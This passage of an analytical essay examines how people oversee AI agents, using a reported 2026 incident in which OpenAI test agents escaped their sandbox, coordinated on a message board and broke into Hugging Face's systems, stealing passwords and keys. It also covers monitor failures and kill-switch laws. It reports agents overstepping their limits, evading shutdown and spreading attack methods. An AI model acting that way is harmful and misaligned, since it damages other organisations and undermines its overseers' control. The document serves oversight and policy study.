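That last alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of more of OpenAI's own systems. To stop a model completely, an overseer also has to know everywhere it is running. OpenAI believed it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, but found another copy running on 29 July.

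Even so, people had time to stop the agents. About 76 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first leak from Hugging Face's systems. The agents then took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one of its machines to having administrator access across several groups of machines. A response as slow as the one on 19 July would have fitted into either period if someone had recognised the danger at the start. Instead, OpenAI acted six days after the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack had faded partly because many agents reached the end of their runs.

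Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that its automated monitoring detected the intrusion by connecting separate signals. The company didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data had been affected.

### How people supervise agents in ordinary use

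Most organisations give their agents much less autonomy. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and found that 68 percent of 86 deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Intervening this often is a form of pacing that keeps each review short, but a single step can still send a payment or delete a database.

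Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. Half of the agent's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in October 2025. New users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with around 750 sessions of experience.

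The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, rather than giup oversight. But the rate may be higher because users who no longer approve each step have to interrupt to change anything, so it doesn't prove that they paid closer attention.

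Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. This could mean they have stopped reading the requests, or that most requests are reasonable.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions these agents took with tools, and only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible. Even at that low rate, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would have 8,000 irreversible ones daily. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions from records, which give little indication of whether anybody was really watching.

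### Checking before and reviewing afterwards

An overseer can check an agent's action before it takes effect or review it afterwards. Checking beforehand can prevent harm, but it delays the work, and the overseer usually has to judge one action at a time. Reviewing later doesn't slow the agent down and lets the overseer look at a whole sequence of actions. For example, opening a customer list, compressing a file and uploading something are each ordinary, but together they may amount to theft.

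OpenAI uses both methods. In its coding product, a second model can examine actions that need special permission before they run, and either block them or ask the user. When the company tested this on records from the Hugging Face attack, the second model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. For training and testing, OpenAI has expanded a system that checks agents' reasoning and sequences of actions for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and pages them at any hour about the most serious cases.

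Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule would have changed the decision on 27 June, because responders would have had to pause the run unless they could show it was safe. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

A person might therefore need about an hour to pause an agent after the system detects a problem. That would be fast enough to stop an intruder that needs 13 hours to spread, but not a refund agent that can lose $2,000 a second. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company made this estimate after it knew what the attack looked like, and the people who received the alarm in June let the run continue.

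Review afterwards also depends on being able to repair what the agent did. Wang and colleagues, whose study includes the agent that renamed itself, examined 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. The error typically entered 18 percent of the way through a run and stayed hidden for another 67 percent, so a reviewer of a 100-step run would have had about 67 steps to find it. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but no response removed the error.

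Restoring the agent to its earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent can even add to the harm, because some systems then repeat payments they have already made. An AI model classified the runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The study also included only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch their own mistakes.

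### Oversight saturation

Both methods produce alerts or requests that somebody has to judge. Reid and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the risks of multi-agent systems. Oversight is saturated when alerts arrive at least as fast as the overseers can judge them, so any further alert lengthens the queue.

The trouble starts before that point. Suppose an overseer needs three minutes on average to judge an alert, so she can handle 20 an hour. If alerts arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time until she has dealt with one:

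Hours per alert = 1 ÷ (alerts she can judge per hour − alerts arriving per hour)

With 10 alerts an hour, her intervention time is six minutes. It rises to 30 minutes with 18 alerts and an hour with 19. At 20, the queue grows without limit. If each agent produces one alert an hour, adding the nineteenth agent doubles her intervention time, even though she works just as quickly and makes no more mistakes.

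The formula assumes that alerts are independent, which is often wrong for agents that communicate. On 11 July, an agent posted a successful method on the message board, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to use it. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during that period joined the attack. An overseer would have faced hundreds of alerts at once, all about the same development.

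Checking each agent separately can also miss what they do together. The number of pairs that could communicate grows from 190 among 20 agents to more than 700,000 among 1,200. Some of the agents in July risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. Someone who saw only one of those agents' records might have concluded that it was performing poorly.

When agents cross from one organisation to another, each overseer may lack the information or authority it needs. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs from those that several govern under agreed rules, and from the open internet, where nobody has overall authority. OpenAI could stop the agents but didn't know what they were doing at Hugging Face, which could see the damage but didn't know who was causing it. The companies linked the damage to the agents on 20 July, when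 they compared the stolen passwords and keys each had found.

Telukunta and colleagues add that better technology can make saturation worse, because the more easily a company can launch new agents, the faster their interactions outgrow its capacity to supervise them. They propose an error budget, which sets how many bad decisions are acceptable over a period and reduces the agents' autonomy as they use it up. For example, a company might allow ten wrong refunds a month and require approval for every payment once the agents reach that limit. The approver would then have the most work when the agents are making the most mistakes, so the company would also have to slow the agents down.

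### Machines for the volume, people for the boundaries

Based on the law of requisite variety, Telukunta and colleagues favour having machines handle the volume while people set the boundaries and answer for the consequences. Many practitioners have also reached this division of labour.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events in the attack. The agents took hours, and Hugging Face estimates that the work would usually have taken days. The company lost time at first because commercial AI models refused to help, as their safeguards couldn't distinguish a company studying an attack from someone planning one. It switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and advises other companies to have one ready in advance.

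Automated monitors can also reduce the work for people who still oversee agents. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its automatic permission checker for Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of agents overreaching. If agents took 100,000 actions and overreached in 100 of them, a checker with those error rates would stop 83 of the 100 and about 400 harmless actions. A person would then have about 483 cases to review instead of 100,000. Roughly five in six would be false alarms, and the person would not see the 17 harmful actions that the checker missed.

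People can set boundaries for agents at their own pace, and some might have helped against the Hugging Face attack. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and some of these may have been impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to join the board. OpenAI could have removed the doubtful tasks or shortened the runs without any monitoring, although it would have learned less about what its models could do from shorter runs.

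But the isolated environment was also a boundary, and it failed. A boundary that people set once and never test may only seem to remove the need to watch the system. OpenAI now requires several independent barriers around its riskiest tests and plans to have its own models attack those barriers regularly to find weaknesses.

### When the monitor shares the agent's faults

A more serious objection is that an automated monitor may fail in the same cases as the agent it watches, like a backup computer of identical design. Many agents and monitors come from the same few families of language models, which learn from similar text by similar methods. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 of every 100 harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one of the 100 actions will get past both. If eight of the ten that each monitor misses are cases that fool any model with that training, at least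 eight will get past both.

The records in the METR and Redwood investigation were far too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and it made errors that took them some time to notice. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule that out. They believed a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI.

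Using a model from another developer should make shared faults less likely, though probably not rare. Designers can also give the monitor different information from the agent. Anthropic's permission checker doesn't receive the messages in which the agent explains itself, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. Simpler programs can also help. A rule that blocks every connection to an unapproved address has none of a language model's weaknesses, but it can't detect a harmful message sent to an approved address.

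People can also check a random sample of what the monitor has passed. A reviewer who carefully examines 300 items and finds nothing wrong can be about 95 percent confident that the monitor misjudges fewer than 1 percent of the items it passes. This takes the same effort whether there are 10,000 items or 10 million. But 1 percent of 70,000 messages is 700, and a sample of 300 would probably miss the one in which an agent first posted a stolen password.

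## What AI laws and official guidance ask of an overseer

Companies have so far mostly chosen their own mix of monitors, limits and human reviewers, but laws and official guidance are starting to narrow that choice. The EU AI Act already applies in part. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the American government order a company to shut down an AI system. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published advice for organisations that run AI agents.

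| Text | Who must act | When | Deadline for stopping the system | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers and users of high-risk systems | While the system is in use | None | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Continuously | None | Applies since August 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies | After a government order, but they must always be able to stop the system | None | Bill in a House committee |
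| NCSC interim advice | Organisations that build or run agents | When someone detects or reports an incident | "Immediately" | Voluntary |

None of these texts specifies, in seconds or minutes, how quickly a system must be stopped. Older fields have more specific time limits. RTS 6 requires a trading firm's monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds, and ONR advises that nobody should need to act in the first half hour of a fast-developing fault at a reactor.

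### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include programs that sort job applicants or assess people's credit, as well as safety components in the electricity supply and in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that pays refunds would normally not count as high-risk.

The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed the original date for the listed uses, August 2026, but many guides still give it.

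The company that makes a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
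- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The list of oversight requirements mostly describes a person "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. This person must have help noticing and understanding what the system is doing, as well as a way to act.

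Whether a person can do all this in time depends on the use. Suppose a program rejects 5,000 job applicants in a minute, and its overseer discovers the next morning that it marked down everyone who had taken a career break. She can still reverse the decisions if the employer hasn't filled the jobs. Many of the listed uses are like this because their output is a decision about a person, which a better decision can replace.

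If an AI system had controlled the voltage of Spain's power grid, a stop button would have been useless in the 22 seconds that dispatchers had. Switching off the controller might also have made things worse, since a grid has no safe off state. To meet the requirement of a safe halt, the maker of such a system would probably have to install a simpler controller that could take over.

The maker's duties therefore depend on how "effectively" is read. On a weak reading, the maker complies by giving the overseer information and a button, even if the overseer can't use the button in time. On a stronger reading, oversight has to achieve Article 14's aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The maker would then have to measure how long overseers take to respond, compare this with how quickly harm can occur, and add automatic protection wherever people are too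 slow.

I think the stronger reading fits the Act better. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, particularly where risks remain after the Act's other requirements are applied. Article 9 requires makers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Together, these articles allow makers to rely on automatic protection for the first minutes, as reactor designers do. But the Act doesn't state this explicitly, and a maker could still try to comply with only a button and a manual.

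The user of a system that identifies people remotely, for instance by matching their faces to a database, generally can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Authorities may waive the second check for policing and border control if the law considers it disproportionate. This is direct command, and it takes a lot of work. If the system produces 60 matches an hour and each check takes two minutes, checking every match twice would occupy four people full time. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph may also make the same mistake.

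### Article 55 and general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and mitigate the risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against theft and tampering. The article doesn't require a stop button or a person to watch the model.

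A developer can therefore meet its duty under Article 55 even if nobody could stop a particular action in time. The article resembles the slow loop in Ashby's homeostat because the developer has to change the safeguards when they stop working. It also helps only with failures that people can survive, as that loop does.

Developers who follow a voluntary code of practice for Article 55 must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of becoming aware of it. A rule like this would have shortened OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare case, but not its delay in noticing it. The report also goes to regulators, though the owner of the computers that the agent entered may need it most urgently.

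Alex Goryachev, who writes about AI governance on his own website, notes that the European Commission gained further powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can now request measures as severe as restricting a model or withdrawing it from the EU market. Such measures are reasonable for a model that keeps causing trouble, but far too slow to stop an agent that is already moving money.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

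The Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, was introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The first part of the bill would require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version. Despite its name, the bill allows for pacing and constraint.

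The second part lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act after a "covered incident". The secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Outside structured testing, any of these would count as a covered incident:

- something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
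- the system hides its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and that the department would have no direct access to its servers. The company would have to confirm as soon as practicable that it had complied, but the bill sets no deadline for the stop. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which would remain in force in the meantime. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

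The damage threshold comes too late for a fast fault. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, so at that average rate its losses would have passed $100 million in about ten minutes. Three senior officials could hardly have learned of the problem in that time, let alone agreed on what to do. The other triggers don't require any damage, so they could permit an earlier order.

Those earlier triggers are also broad. One of the bill's examples of lost control is a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission. A coding agent that edited its own permissions file to finish a harmless task might qualify. The secretary's order would have to be proportionate, which should prevent a shutdown over something so minor, but officials would still have a lot of discretion. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it "dangerously unclear"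 who should trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill specifies that the secretary gives the order, but it is much vaguer about when an order would be justified.

The bill's exception for structured testing could leave out the most relevant cases. The four incidents of 2026 described earlier all happened during testing or training. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find weaknesses, as taking place in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exception ends when an agent escapes. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define. The EU AI Act has a similar gap, because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Developers do need to provoke bad behaviour in tests without each success counting as an emergency, but the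 exception should end when an agent reaches somebody else's computers.

Goryachev reports that the bill is with the House Committee on Homeland Security. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* reports that a Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button".

The British government, by contrast, has rejected calls for an AI kill switch, Hale (2026) reported on 14 September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The objection in his headline is that superintelligent systems created in the United States would steamroll Britain anyway. That is a fair point about systems running abroad, but it doesn't justify leaving British companies unable to stop their own agents. In October, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that the Cyber Security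 and Resilience Bill would probably include some AI protections, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. These would focus on reporting and disclosing incidents, which could shorten delays like the one in the Medicare case.

### Whether a shutdown power would work

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to systems that can cause catastrophic harm. I think the bill's best part is the duty to maintain a working shutdown. A company that had to keep track of every copy of a model, and practise stopping them all, would be less likely to overlook one in an emergency, as OpenAI did in July 2026. The power to give orders also helps, because a company that earns money from a system may be reluctant to switch it off.

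*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that kill switches are already common in industry, such as the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when they detect hazardous conditions. These systems can stop a process without waiting for three officials to confer, so the precedent supports automatic shutdown more strongly than shutdown by government order. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

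Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, doubts that the government could use the bill quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might do only what the law requires and treat that as safe. The second worry is realistic, since Knight Capital's staff had concluded that the firm complied with the rule on trading controls. The article's concern that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face attack is less convincing, because the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI publicly disclosed its role.

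Even a fast shutdown doesn't undo what an agent has already done. If an agent has posted a stolen password, anyone who copied it can keep using it after the agent stops. A program the agent installed on another computer may also keep running. The overseer would also need a record of what the agent did and the means to cancel passwords and warn the people affected, which a duty to stop the model doesn't cover.

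A shutdown can also harm people who rely on the system. IT Brew raises this problem and asks whether the company that sells the software or the one that uses it should decide. How cautious to be depends on how often alarms are real. Suppose a shutdown costs customers $3 million and prevents $30 million of damage when the alarm is real. Shutting down at every alarm saves money on average if more than one alarm in ten is real. If slowing the model costs only $300,000 and prevents as much damage, it saves money when more than one alarm in a hundred is real. This is a good argument for the gentler measures in the House bill.

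Finally, the system may run somewhere its overseers can't reach. Helen Toner, who directs CSET, says in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that AI can run on computers outside US jurisdiction. She expects emergency shutdowns at several layers to help with some problems but not all.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials couldn't lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system fast enough to stop it. The paper considers a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, the case in which officials would most want this option. Officials would first have to find the right building, and they would probably need a court order if the company refused to act. Even then, the data centre might switch to backup power, as data centres did in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The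 paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system instead of how anyone would do it.

### The NCSC's advice

The NCSC's practical interim advice of 20 August 2026 is not law, and the agency plans to replace it with formal guidance. According to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), organisations should first decide whether people will be in, on or out of the loop, and apply stronger controls to agents that act more freely.

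According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should run agents for riskier uses in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. Organisations should block network connections by default where possible and allow only those the task requires. Each agent should have its own identity, with passwords and keys that give it only the access it needs, for a short time if possible. These controls limit what the agent can do, so they can still work when the overseer is slow.

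Suppose an agent's key to a customer database expires after 15 minutes, and the overseer takes six hours to notice that someone has stolen the key. The thief can use it for at most 15 minutes instead of six hours. But if the agent itself is at fault and can renew the key automatically, the expiry won't stop the agent, so the company would need a separate check before each renewal.

The NCSC also recommends that a named person be responsible for the agent, that someone monitor risky activity in real time, and that the organisation be able to halt the agent immediately. Real-time monitoring is the hardest of these for a person to do. In May, the NCSC and agencies in four other countries had issued related guidance, which warned that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing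 Agentic AI Use*. The full text, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a co-author, also advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks, which may be less risky than giving them to an agent.

In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx says someone must be able to stop an agent "without a meeting". A company can arrange this by authorizing its on-call staff in advance to stop the agent. Otherwise, an overseer who understands the problem may have to wait for a manager's approval.

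The NCSC also advises organisations to make it easy for others to see which agents are theirs. This would help people when someone else's agent enters their computers. A clear label might have let Hugging Face call OpenAI at once, although an agent trying to avoid detection might remove its label.

The NCSC warns that agents may also find weaknesses in a sandbox or other controls around them, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached the internet. It therefore recommends keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the service that runs the model separate from one another where possible. People could then still cut the agent off from the model if it took over its supporting systems.
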